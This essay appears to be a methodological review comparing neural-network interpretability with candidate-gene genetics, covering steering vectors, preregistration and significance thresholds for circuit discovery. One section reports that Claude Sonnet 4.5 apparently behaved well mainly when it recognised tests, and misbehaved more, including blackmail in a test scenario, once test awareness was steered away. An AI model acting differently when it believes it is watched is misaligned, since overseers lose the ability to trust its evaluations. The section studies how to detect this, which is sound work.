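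The compression argument is stronger against explaining an entire model than against explaining one behaviour, which may use only a small part of the model. But Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a single behaviour that was hard to explain. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that handled one task. Those parts performed worse when the researchers slightly changed the task's format.

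They also warn that short explanations leave out unusual cases, which are often the risky ones. Zhang and colleagues' IOI results fit this concern, since circuits that matched nearly all of GPT-2 small's correct answers reproduced fewer than half of its mistakes. The usual behaviour may depend on a few large effects while the exceptions depend on many small ones.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the search for complete explanations in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). His team trained models designed to have simpler circuits, and explained their behaviours with about six channels and neurons. The IOI circuit, which explains a behaviour of roughly similar complexity, has 1,664 channels across 26 attention heads.

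This shows that a network can perform such a task with a few identifiable parts, but not that ordinary networks do. Similarly, breeding a plant whose height depends on one gene would reveal little about what determines height in wild plants. Gao expects the approach could extend to existing models, but also writes that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding.

Google DeepMind's team takes a middle position. It thinks networks have some clear structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. The genetic equivalent would be a trait influenced by a few variants with large effects, like those in APOE, and thousands with tiny effects. This view seems the most plausible, and it suggests that claims about a behaviour's main causes will hold up better than claims to have explained all of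 it.

### Does a useful finding have to be true?

Google DeepMind's team has largely given up on complete explanations. It recommends that researchers choose a practical problem, try the simplest methods first and judge an idea by whether it helps solve the problem. A false explanation should eventually fail such tests, so this approach could keep interpretability from repeating the failure of candidate gene studies.

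The team's main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector for test awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

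This was useful because it showed that the 0% was misleading. But a useful intervention doesn't prove the explanation behind it. Prozac's success in treating depression made the serotonin transporter gene a plausible candidate without showing that the claims about 5-HTTLPR were true.

The vector might have made Sonnet 4.5 behave worse for a reason unrelated to tests. Google DeepMind says the vector could include a concept related to misalignment, in which case the model might never have misbehaved without the steering. The team doubts this happened but considers it important to check. It also reports that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario. If someone tries 20 vectors that do nothing, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to work.

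Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, show that a steering vector's name can be misleading. They made one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for utilitarianism, which judges it by its effect on welfare. Prompting three models to use one theory made their answers more typical of that theory and less typical of the other. But the two vectors had nearly the same effect. At the lower of two strengths, between a fifth and more than half of the paired answers were identical word for word.

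Both vectors mostly contained a general request to apply some ethical theory. A researcher who had compared only the Kantian vector with random directions could have concluded that it controlled Kantian reasoning. Vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones did have different effects, so the method can work.

Xu and Sun say test-awareness steering needs the same kind of check. Tim Hua, who has run similar experiments, says Anthropic's prompts for Sonnet 4.5 included text describing a scenario as real or fictional. A vector made from such prompts might affect whether the model represents its situation as fictional, which isn't quite the same as representing it as a test.

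Test awareness may not be a single thing either. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) reports that the model Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when it interpreted the request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it interpreted it as a test of its boundaries.

Better evidence comes from a model whose behaviour researchers already understand. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* trained a model to add a particular kind of annotation to its code during tests but not in normal use. Steering against test awareness made the model act as if it were in normal use. This supports the explanation for Sonnet 4.5, although awareness that researchers trained into a model may be easier to remove than awareness that arose by accident.

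*SteerCheck* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to choose a fair comparison. Luo, Liang and Xuan tested a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from telling users what they want to hear. The vector had a larger effect than any of 320 random directions. They made another 320 directions from the same examples after randomly flipping which answer in each pair counted as the good one. Four of these outperformed the original, so it failed the strict threshold they had set in advance. But all four pointed in nearly the same direction as the original, so they aren't strong evidence that the vector's label was wrong.

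A forum post called *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more broadly that judging research by its results on a task favours whatever improves the score, whether or not anyone understands why. That is a real drawback if the aim is understanding, but some applications do test an explanation. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* notes that discovering induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model. If building a mechanism into a new model improves the model, that is better evidence for the mechanism than finding a vector that changes an old model's answers.

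### Where interpretability may be worse off

Geneticists agreed that replicating a finding meant testing the same variant and the same trait in new people. A variant first studied in the 1990s could still be tested in 2019, along with other variants across the genome. Interpretability researchers have no such agreement. A head in one model has no exact counterpart in another, and researchers have variously studied neurons, heads, SAE features and directions. Makelov and colleagues call the proper definition of these building blocks a central question for the field. Without a shared definition, one team can count a finding as replicated because a new model uses a similar algorithm, while another counts it as a failure because the heads are different. Even if they agree on the unit, several explanations may fit the evidence equally well, leaving no way to identify the true one.

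The models also change much faster than people do. Geneticists could combine new samples with old ones until they had data on millions of people. AI developers may replace a model before anyone has confirmed a finding about it, and researchers can't simply combine results from the old model with results from the new one.

This problem has already come up with test-awareness steering. About two months after Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and repeated the experiment. Hua reports that steering again made the model less likely to mention being tested, but this time had little effect on its rate of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had changed the training, partly by removing prompts that resembled the tests. Hua tentatively suggests that Opus 4.5 relied less on recognising a test as a reminder to behave well. The steering may instead have suppressed what the model wrote about tests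 but not its awareness of them, or the original explanation for Sonnet 4.5 may have been wrong. Because the two models were trained differently, the different result can't show which explanation is true.

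## What does preregistration add, and what can it not do?

Hua's explanations for the Opus 4.5 result all came after the experiment, and it is usually easy to explain a result once you know it. Preregistration removes some of the freedom to fit an explanation to the result, because researchers write down their hypotheses, their analysis and the result that would count as success before they look at the test data. Culverhouse and Border did this for candidate genes, and two studies from November 2026 did it for neural networks.

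### What to fix, and how to lock it

Researchers usually start by trying prompts, layers and methods on one set of data until they have a hypothesis worth testing. They then preregister a plan that fixes everything they could otherwise adjust to get a better result: the exact version of the model, the layers or components, the direction or circuit, the strength of the intervention, the measure, the rules for excluding data, and the threshold for success. Then they run the analysis once on held-out data.

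In psychology, researchers have to preregister their plan before they collect any data. That rule means less in interpretability, because a network can produce new data in seconds. The plan instead needs to come before anyone runs the analysis on the test data, and outsiders can't easily check that it did.

The simplest way to lock a plan is to deposit it in a public registry, such as OSF Registries, which keeps a dated copy. Programmers often use the version-control system git instead, where a commit saves a dated snapshot of a project's files. Each commit has a fingerprint calculated from its contents, so changing the plan later would change the fingerprint. But the date comes from the author's own computer, and an author who keeps the files private until publication could rewrite the commit history. A commit is much better evidence if someone else received the fingerprint before the test.

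In a registered report, a journal's reviewers assess the hypotheses and methods before the researchers collect data, and the journal agrees to publish the results whatever they are. In 2013, *Cortex* became the first journal to accept such reports, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. Reviewers can object to a weak test while there is still time to change it, but usually nobody raises such objections when a plan is only posted to a registry or recorded in a commit.

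Machine-learning researchers have tried this too, at workshops in 2020 and 2021 hosted by NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Reviewers judged study proposals before there were any results. The proposal for the first workshop, *The pre-registration experiment*, argues that because the field typically rewards only positive results, research groups unknowingly repeat each other's failures. The proposal for the second workshop, *The pre-registration workshop*, asks reviewers to assess the arguments and the experimental design instead of comparing numbers. Both workshops were trials, and in 2026 *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* was still urging conferences to encourage or require preregistration.

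### Wrong signs in five language models

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) studies a common mistake in mathematics, in which a language model gets one plus or minus sign wrong in otherwise correct work. One such mistake led Qwen-2.5-72B to calculate a determinant (a number computed from a square grid of numbers) as 323 instead of 83.

The team tested five open models on two tasks, 4×4 determinants and integration by parts in calculus. They used 1,000 solutions, some right and some wrong, to choose layers and pass marks, and kept another 2,253 for the test. They first converted the activations at every layer into scores for plus and minus. In 70% to 100% of clear errors, depending on the model and task, the preference for the wrong sign peaked in the last quarter of the network.

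They then tried to change the sign. Each model has weights that turn its final activations into a score for each possible next word or symbol. Subtracting the weights for plus from the weights for minus gives a direction $\hat{d}$ (scaled to length 1) that raises the score for minus and lowers the score for plus. In two late layers of each model, the team changed the layer's output $h$ to

$$h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

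where $\alpha$ is the dose. If the output's value along $\hat{d}$ is 2, a dose of 1 reduces it to 0 and a dose of 3 reduces it to −4. This is how often a dose of 3 turned a minus into a plus in solutions with errors, in the discovery and held-out cases together:

| Model | Determinants | Integration by parts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 33 of 84 (39%) | 33 of 61 (54%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42 of 121 (35%) | 21 of 26 (81%) |
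| Mistral-Small-24B | 62 of 185 (34%) | 69 of 91 (76%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 11 of 39 (28%) | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| Phi-4-14B | 6 of 173 (3%) | 4 of 108 (4%) |

A random direction of the same strength changed 1 of 923 signs. However, in Llama, the intervention also changed 131 of 138 correct minuses on determinants but none of the 72 correct pluses, so the direction seems to represent "minus" rather than "wrong".

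Phi-4 settled on its signs at least as late as the other models, but steering barely changed its answers. Its preference for the wrong sign was much stronger, with a median lead of 17.8 on determinants, compared with about 7.5 or less in the others. About 15 layers contributed to that lead. Steering roughly halved it, which usually isn't enough to change the answer. One clear exception like this refutes the assumption that if you know where a network makes a decision, you also know how to change it.

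Agarwal and colleagues made six predictions for each model, covering where the sign is determined, which layers push towards it and what happens when someone intervenes. They committed each model's plan to git before testing the model on its held-out cases. One prediction for Gemma had no pass mark, and 23 of the other 29 passed. For Phi, they predicted that steering would fail, probably because it had already failed on the discovery cases.

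Four of the six failures were in Gemma. According to the paper's appendix, the discovery data had pointed to layers 55 and 58, but the held-out data pointed to 58 and 60. The team still scored the original layers. Qwen failed because a predicted difference between pluses and minuses appeared in layer 79 instead of layers 75 and 78. Without a fixed plan, the team could have named the better layers and reported almost complete success.

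They could also have raised the dose. In exploratory tests on the discovery cases, a dose of 12 in a single layer changed 29 of Phi's 40 errors on integration by parts. A team that chose the dose after seeing the results could have claimed that steering works in all five models, which is nearly the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

### Three studies of fluid flow

*Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026) tested whether small networks trained on simulated two-dimensional flow represent physical quantities such as enstrophy, which measures the overall strength of the swirling. Each of the three studies had a plan that fixed the verdict for every possible outcome in advance. In the second and third, the software would not open the test data unless the plan was committed and unmodified. Modgil also recorded a fingerprint of every trained network beforehand, so that nobody could swap in a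 better one.

| What Modgil tested | Main pass mark | Result and verdict | What a looser rule would have allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a network that predicts the flow organises its activations around physical quantities | Probes must do clearly better than on an untrained network for three of five quantities, including one compulsory one | Three of five, without the compulsory one: not supported | "Partly supported", by dropping the compulsory quantity |
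| Whether redrawing the flow makes enstrophy prominent in a network, and a common training penalty reduces this | Prominence must fall by at least 0.20 in two types of network | Enstrophy was prominent, but the falls were 0.34 and 0.15: partly supported | Full support, by using the networks from the exploratory stage |
| Whether a new design gives researchers directions for steering both the strength and the shape of the flow | Both directions must work in at least four of five new training runs | Three of five: partly supported | Five of five, by accepting either of two methods for finding the shape direction |

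In the first study, probes explained 93% of the variation in enstrophy when applied to the trained network, compared with 73% for the untrained version. Many researchers would have published that as evidence that the network had learned physics. But Modgil had made the test on another quantity compulsory, the share of the area where rotation dominates, so that a network couldn't pass just by tracking how strong the flow was. For that quantity, the variation explained rose only from 46% to 51%.

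The comparison networks mattered at least as much as the pass mark. The looser rule would also have passed a network trained on made-up physics and another that had seen only still frames. Anyone who ran those comparisons and reported them honestly would have doubted the claim, even without a preregistration.

The second study shows why it helps to require new training runs. On the same held-out data, the exploratory networks would have passed with a fall of 0.26, compared with only 0.15 for the new networks. Because the hypothesis came from studying the exploratory networks, testing them on new flow data would not have shown that their result was partly luck.

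The third study fell one run short of passing. A second method found a working shape direction in both of the failed runs. Modgil reports this but labels the reading as chosen after the fact and doesn't count it towards the verdict. Counting it would give each run two chances to succeed. If two independent methods each work 60% of the time, there is about a 42% chance that at least one method will work in each of the five runs.

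Five runs are also too few to estimate the design's reliability precisely. Three successes in five are compatible with a success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. A design that works in 80% of runs would still fall short of the required four successes in five about a quarter of the time. "Partly supported" is therefore a fair verdict, but the shortfall is not good evidence that the design is unreliable.

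### Pass marks that are too easy

A preregistered test can still be so weak that almost any result would pass. In the tests on Llama and Qwen, steering only had to shrink the written sign's lead on average, and shrink it more at higher doses, while a random direction did almost nothing. It didn't have to change any signs. The team had built $\hat{d}$ from the weights that score plus and minus, so subtracting it from a late layer was almost certain to produce this pattern. Phi, the model that resisted steering, would very probably have passed too, since its lead shrank by 8.04 on average, compared with 8.14 for Qwen.

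The thresholds also varied between models. Gemma counted as steerable if at least 5% of signs changed, and Phi counted as resistant if no more than 10% did. A rate of 7% would therefore have confirmed both that Gemma could be steered and that Phi could not. The actual rates, 27% for Gemma and 4% for Phi, were far enough apart that the overlap didn't matter, but a reviewer should have objected to the thresholds beforehand.

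The total of 23 passes also depends on some generous counting. It includes Llama's steering test, which the team added after locking the plan and labels as exploratory. Phi's first prediction counted as a pass even though Phi narrowly missed the threshold on one of the two tasks, because its plan pooled them. A similar result for Mistral counted as a near miss.

A preregistered paper's headline figures may also differ from the ones in its plan. On determinants, the preference for the wrong sign peaked late in 52% of Mistral's held-out errors, which passed the plan's threshold of 40%. The main text gives 95% because it counts only errors in which the model clearly preferred the sign it wrote. Agarwal and colleagues disclose the difference, and there are good reasons to leave out unclear cases. But a reader who knew only that the claim was preregistered would probably assume that 95% was the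 preregistered result.

### What happened before the plan

Preregistration doesn't stop researchers from exploring for months, finding the one analysis that works and then registering it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* describes a simulation of anchoring, the tendency to give a higher estimate after seeing a high number. Across 2,430 reasonable combinations of models, prompts and analysis rules, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse. A researcher who had already seen these results could preregister a combination that gave the one they wanted.

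Held-out data gives some protection against chance findings, because a pattern that exists only by chance in the discovery data should disappear in the test. But if one prompt reliably produces anchoring and another reliably doesn't, a researcher can register only the first and pass the test on new data without faking anything. The paper's proposed template therefore includes a history of pilot tests, with the number of prompts and models the researchers tried. Researchers could still lie, but to hide a pilot test they would have to make a false statement rather than just leave it out.

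The paper argues that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because researchers can easily keep searching until they find a result they like. Some economists have argued that preregistration is pointless for such experiments. Sharing the code doesn't solve the problem, because the code reproduces only the analysis that the researchers chose to keep. The paper's argument is convincing for the original study. However, other people can also easily test the claim on new prompts, which may be more informative than a perfect record of how the first team found it.

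Modgil mentions about 70 pilot runs before the first study, but readers can't reproduce them from the published files. An AI coding agent drafted the plans, ran the experiments and kept the log, and Modgil approved each plan. No outsider reviewed the plans or held a copy. The best reason to believe the plans were written before the results is that none of the three studies fully succeeded. Someone inventing a plan afterwards would be unlikely to set targets that their own results had missed.

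Agarwal and colleagues also kept their own commits, and their paper is inconsistent about what one of them contained. The main text lists Gemma's locked layers as 58 and 60, but the preregistration appendix lists 55 and 58. Gemma passed only its steering test, and the number of changed signs in that test matches the run that steered layers 58 and 60. If they chose layer 60 based on the held-out data, as the appendix implies, the test wasn't fair. The mismatch may be only a write-up error, but an independent registry would have made it easy to check.

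Preregistration lets researchers keep exploring, as long as they label exploratory findings as exploratory. Modgil's title comes from an exploratory result. One direction predicted the shape of the flow with a correlation of at least 0.97, but pushing the activations along it barely changed the flow. The explanation for Phi's resistance is exploratory too. Both are plausible and interesting, but neither has passed a test specified in advance.

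*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the same labels in a study of the similarity between different networks' representations of the same inputs. Its preregistered tests confirmed the main predictions in two simplified mathematical models, but several of the predictions failed on ordinary trained networks, which didn't meet the theory's assumptions.

### Do researchers follow their plans?

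Researchers often don't follow the plans they preregister. In *A registered report of preregistration practices in studies of electroencephalogram (EEG)*, Clayson, Carbine and colleagues examined studies that measure the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The Transmitter reports that 92 of 385 preregistered studies had led to published papers, and only 15 of those papers fully followed their plans. On average, a paper matched 60% of what the researchers had registered.

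Clayson doesn't think this reflects fraud. Busy researchers may not bother to report small changes that seem unlikely to affect the results. But a reader can't tell a harmless change from a convenient one if the paper mentions neither. Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* cites a similar finding from psychology, that about half of preregistered experiments failed to report all of their planned hypotheses.

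Interpretability researchers should find it easier to follow a plan, because they can write the whole analysis as a program, lock it and run it once, as Modgil did. Scoring brain recordings requires many small decisions, some of which are hard to foresee.

Even with perfect plans, researchers can preregister whichever design is likely to give a new answer, which Maziarz calls "pre-hacking". Maziarz argues that journals encourage this by rewarding results that differ from earlier ones, and that it is possible because many results depend on small choices of method. The result would be a collection of careful, preregistered studies that contradict one another.

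This could easily happen with circuits. Two teams could each register one specification from Mahale's grid, follow it exactly and publish incompatible accounts of GPT-2 small. Mahale avoided this by registering the whole grid. The template for experiments with AI agents lets researchers do the same if they also state in advance how they will combine the results.

### Does preregistration make a test more severe?

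Suppose two researchers each run the same single analysis on the same data, but only one registers it beforehand. Their evidence is equally strong, but only readers of the registered study can check that the researcher didn't run 19 other analyses.

Defenders of preregistration often draw on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severity. In her view, a hypothesis passes a severe test if it would very probably have failed had it been false. The psychologist Daniël Lakens argues that preregistration lets others judge how severe a test was. For example, if a researcher ran three tests and reported only the one that succeeded, readers could learn of the other two from a plan that listed all three.

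Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, objects that Karl Popper, whom these defenders also cite, had a different measure:

$$\text{severity} = \frac{P(e \mid h, b)}{P(e \mid b)}$$

Here $e$ is the result, $h$ the hypothesis and $b$ the background knowledge. A test is severe if the result is much more probable given the hypothesis than it would be otherwise. Severity depends on whether the result was surprising and whether a serious rival theory predicted something else, and other scientists can debate both questions in public without seeing a preregistered plan. When or why the researcher thought of the hypothesis makes no difference.

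Some of the best evidence in interpretability supports Rubin's point. Wang and colleagues' prediction that repeating the other name would cause GPT-2 small to make more mistakes was risky, and preregistering it wouldn't have made its success much more convincing.

But Popper's measure can be misleading if nobody knows how the researcher found the result. Suppose a result has an 80% chance of occurring if the hypothesis is true and a 5% chance on background knowledge alone. Its severity is the ratio of the two, 16. Now suppose the researcher tried 20 independent analyses and reported one that worked. On background knowledge alone, there was a 64% chance that at least one would work, so the severity can't be more than about 1.6. Rubin would count only the tests that a researcher formally uses to reach a conclusion. But in a field where software can try thousands of analyses overnight, readers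 also need to know about the analyses that weren't used.

Rubin's second argument is harder to answer. Many supporters call preregistration "a plan, not a prison" and let researchers change the analysis if the data reveal a problem. But if different data would have led researchers to make different changes, nobody can calculate how often the whole procedure produces false positives, even if they report every change. One solution is to run the original analysis as well, base the verdict on it, and label any improved version as exploratory. Modgil did this when a second method rescued the two failed runs.

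### A model preregistration for a circuit

This invented plan is for a researcher who has already found a possible IOI circuit in Pythia-410m and wants to test it.

| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | The 20 attention heads in the attached list choose the right name by detecting the repeated name and copying the other one. |
| Model | Pythia-410m, final version, with the fingerprint of its weights. |
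| Search so far | We tried two search methods, three measures and 12 sentence templates. The attached log gives every result. |
| Test data | 20,000 prompts from new templates. Nobody has run them through the model. |
| Intervention | We replace the output of every head outside the circuit with its average on corrupted prompts. All MLPs keep running. |
| Measure | How often the circuit and the full model prefer the same name, calculated separately for the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. |
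| Exclusions | Only prompts with a name that the model splits into several tokens. |
| Comparison | 200 random circuits, each with 20 heads. |
| Pass mark 1 | The circuit agrees with the model on at least 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. |
| Pass mark 2 | The circuit beats all 200 random circuits on both figures. |
| Pass mark 3 | Adding a sentence that repeats the other name raises the full model's error rate by at least 10 percentage points more than a sentence of the same length that doesn't. |
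| Verdict | Supported if all three marks pass, partly supported if only the first two do, and otherwise not supported. |
| Changes | We report the original analysis whatever happens, and label anything else exploratory. |
| Lock | A public registry receives this plan, the code and the list of heads before the test. A researcher from another group has approved the pass marks. |

The threshold for wrong answers is deliberately strict, and none of the four IOI circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested in GPT-2 small would have met it.

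## How many components, tasks and models would a convincing study test?

How much a study needs to test depends on its claim. To list the important parts of one network, a researcher needs to test all of its parts, but only in that network. A claim about language models in general requires tests on many networks. The invented plan for Pythia-410m covers one suspected circuit in one network, so even a perfect result would reveal little about parts nobody suspected.

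Candidate gene researchers had the same problem. GWAS researchers collected larger samples, tested variants across the whole genome, used one strict significance threshold, pooled data between research groups, and expected results to replicate before trusting them. Some of these practices are easier for interpretability researchers to copy than others.

### Where the genetic threshold came from

*Twenty years of genome-wide association studies* dates the first GWAS to 2005 but credits a 2007 study by the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium with making the method popular. According to *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, the consortium chose its threshold by deciding how reliable its discoveries should be. It assumed odds of 1 to 100,000 that a given variant affected a disease and a 50% chance of detecting a real effect. It wanted ten true discoveries for every false one. In the notation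 of Ioannidis's formula, the threshold is

$$\alpha = \frac{R(1-\beta)}{\text{desired odds}} = \frac{0.00001 \times 0.5}{10} = 0.0000005$$

The consortium reported 21 associations, and later studies replicated virtually all of them.

Geneticists later adopted a p-value threshold of 0.00000005, which allows for a million independent tests. But people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so many of the tests are not independent. *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans* (Dudbridge and Gusnanto, 2008) accounted for this by shuffling real genetic data many times and recording the smallest p-value from each shuffle. The resulting threshold was 0.000000072, equivalent to about 690,000 independent tests.

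### Every edge in GPT-2 small

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) represents GPT-2 small as a graph with 32,491 edges. Each of the 144 attention heads has three inputs, and each input can receive information from every earlier component, which gives 31,320 edges into heads. Another 1,014 edges go into MLPs and 157 into the final output.

If none of these edges mattered and a researcher tested each one at the 0.05 threshold, about 1,600 would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 1.5 in a million.

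However, researchers can draw the graph in different ways. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses a coarser graph of GPT-2 small, with 2,041 edges. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts edges separately for each position in the prompt, which gives about 590,000 for IOI.

| Graph of GPT-2 small | Edges | Edges passing by chance at 0.05 | Bonferroni threshold | Runs of the model for exact patching on 1,000 prompts |
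|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 2,041 | 102 | 24 in a million | 4 million |
| Standard | 32,491 | 1,625 | 1.5 in a million | 65 million |
| Separate edges for each position | About 590,000 | 29,500 | 0.085 in a million | 1.2 billion |

Two researchers could therefore study the same task in the same model and use thresholds that differ by a factor of almost 300. Geneticists can share one threshold because they agree on what a variant is.

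The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary when tests are correlated, as they are for edges that carry the same information. Researchers could instead use the geneticists' shuffling method. For each prompt, they would randomly keep or reverse the signs of all the edges' measured effects together. They would then average each edge's effects over prompts and record the largest average. Thousands of repeats would show how large an effect chance could produce somewhere in the graph. This needs no further runs of the model, but it assumes that an unimportant edge's effects are equally likely to be positive or negative.

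A less strict option is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) does this for connections between 80 recorded nerve cells. About 316 of the 6,320 possible connections would pass a 0.05 significance threshold by chance. The paper sets the false discovery rate at 10% because it is meant to generate hypotheses. At that rate, a circuit of 300 edges might include about 30 false ones, which is acceptable for a list that someone will check but not for a final explanation.

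Many circuit searches don't use p-values. The method in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) ranks a network's edges by estimated importance and keeps as many as the researcher asks for, so a researcher who asks for 400 edges will get 400 even if the network never learned the task.

### What a full scan costs

Méloux and colleagues count two model runs per edge and prompt for exact patching, so testing all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts takes about 65 million runs. Reusing the unpatched runs would almost halve the total. At an assumed speed of 1,000 runs per second, 65 million runs would take 18 hours, which is feasible for one task. But Llama-3-8B has about 26 million edges on IOI when each position counts separately. Testing them all on 1,000 prompts would take over 50 billion runs, or more than a year and a half even at the same unrealistic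 speed.

Most researchers therefore use edge attribution patching, which estimates an edge's effect as

$$(z' - z) \cdot \nabla L$$

Here $z$ is the signal that the edge carries on the original prompt, $z'$ is the signal on the corrupted prompt, and $\nabla L$ is the slope of the model's error for small changes in the signal. Scoring every edge on a prompt takes only two forward runs and one backward run, which calculates all the slopes. In *Discursive Circuits* (2025), a search of GPT-2 medium with 32 examples took about a minute.

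The estimate can be badly wrong if a small change has no effect but a large one does. For example, pressing a light switch very gently does nothing, even if the switch is connected. Hanna and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring the slope at five points between the corrupted prompt and the original. Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, their circuits were at least as faithful as those from the simpler estimate.

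A reasonable compromise is to scan every edge with the estimate and then patch the best candidates exactly. Checking 1,000 candidates on 1,000 prompts takes about two million runs. Geneticists also save effort by testing selectively. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* explains that about 500,000 well-chosen variants can cover the genome, because each one also provides information about its neighbours. Nobody has shown that neighbouring edges predict an edge's effect as reliably, so an interpretability researcher who skips an edge may miss its effect.

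Even a complete scan tests edges one at a time, but some edges may matter only in combination. For example, the backup heads in the IOI circuit became important only after the name movers stopped working. In genetics, *Exhaustive Genome-Wide Search for SNP-SNP Interactions Across 10 Human Diseases* tested about 45 billion pairs of variants for each disease and needed a significance threshold of one in a trillion. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges. Patching every pair exactly on 1,000 prompts would take about a trillion runs.

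### Significant but tiny

A strict threshold guards against chance findings, but it doesn't show that an edge matters much. Almost every edge has some effect, because a trained network's weights are rarely exactly zero. With enough prompts, nearly all of these effects become statistically significant.

The test statistic for an edge is its average effect divided by the standard error:

$$t = \frac{\text{average effect}}{\text{standard deviation} / \sqrt{n}}$$

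Méloux and colleagues often found edges whose standard deviation was half their average effect. With 1,000 prompts, the average effect of such an edge is about 63 standard errors from zero, and the Bonferroni threshold for GPT-2 small is only about 4.8 standard errors. Interpretability researchers can therefore meet a strict threshold with little extra data, whereas geneticists needed far more people to meet theirs.

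A hypothetical edge might change the logit difference by only 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 1,000 prompts, that average would be 0.6 standard errors from zero, and the edge would fail the test. With 100,000 prompts, as many as Wang and colleagues used, it would be 6.3 standard errors from zero, and the edge would pass easily, even though it changes the model's average logit difference of 3.56 by only about 0.03%.

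More data has a similar effect in genetics. *The Genome-Wide Study of Human Social Behavior and Its Application in Sociology* describes three GWAS of how long people stay in education. A study of about 126,000 people found three variants, one of nearly 300,000 found 74, and one of 1.1 million found 1,274. All these associations may be real, but a circuit is supposed to be a small set of parts that produces most of a behavior.

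Researchers can avoid this problem by setting a minimum effect size in advance and testing whether an edge's effect exceeds it. If the minimum is 1% of the model's logit difference, or about 0.036, the invented edge will fail the test no matter how many prompts they use. An edge with an average effect of 0.1 and the same standard deviation will pass easily.

The excluded edges may still matter together. If 30,000 edges each contributed 0.0005 in the same direction and their effects added up, the total would be 15, more than four times the model's logit difference. Real effects don't simply add, so researchers also need to disable all the excluded edges at once and test how well the remaining edges perform the task. If performance drops sharply, the task may depend on thousands of small contributions, as depression does.

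A study with a negative result should also state the smallest effect it could reliably detect, so that readers can tell which differences it could have missed. Makou and colleagues report that, in their comparison of rare and common words, the smallest advantage their tests had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

### More prompts or more networks?

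A study can be large in several ways, and each supports a different claim:

| More of what | What a good result supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The average effect in this network, on prompts like these, is precise | All the prompts may follow a few templates |
| Components | The search hasn't missed a part with a large effect of its own | Some parts may matter only in combination |
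| Tasks | The search method works for several behaviours | All the tasks may be easy |
| Training runs | The mechanism doesn't depend on the network's random starting weights | It may depend on the design or the training data |
| Model families | Models from different developers share the mechanism | The developers may have used much of the same text |

Interpretability studies most often fall short on the number of training runs and model families. Makou and colleagues found 75 circuits, but in only five networks. *Circuit Condensation* covers 32 combinations of task and model. For most of them, it repeated its own procedure with three random seeds, but it did not repeat the models' original training.

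That procedure trains a model further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges. On IOI, GPT-2 small needed 256 edges before this training and 58 afterwards to reach the same accuracy. Qwen3-4B has 22 times as many possible edges as GPT-2 small, but its circuits were similar in size after the extra training. Seeing this similarity required testing more than one model. However, this result comes from altered models, and Méloux and colleagues found that circuits in larger unaltered models were less stable.

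How many networks are enough? Suppose that a mechanism appears in every one of $n$ networks that a researcher picks at random from some population. With 95% confidence, the share of that population that has the mechanism is at least

$$0.05^{1/n}$$

If a researcher finds the mechanism in five out of five networks, they can be 95% confident only that at least 55% of such networks share it. Ten out of ten raises that minimum to 74%, and claiming at least 90% takes 29 out of 29. A researcher can train 29 copies of a small network from different starting points, but only a few developers can afford to train even one large model. Researchers can instead test many existing models, as *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) does with 14, but these aren't a random sample and may have similar training data.

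Pooling data is also harder, because a head in one model has no exact counterpart in another. Researchers can pool only measurements that make sense in every network, such as the share of an effect that passes through heads with a given role. They must agree beforehand on how to recognise that role.

Geneticists can also check whether a variant matters in people of different ancestry. *High Trans-ethnic Replicability of GWAS Results Implies Common Causal Variants* compared Europeans and East Asians across 28 diseases and found that results from one group often held in the other. The nearest equivalent for neural networks is to test the same description of a mechanism in several model families.

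*Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* describes replication as a common requirement for publishing a GWAS, but real effects can fail to replicate, as the depression results showed. In *LabWAS*, researchers used hospital records to look for 1,313 known associations with laboratory test results and replicated 982, or 75%. They attribute the failures mainly to low statistical power.

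### A shared test for circuit methods

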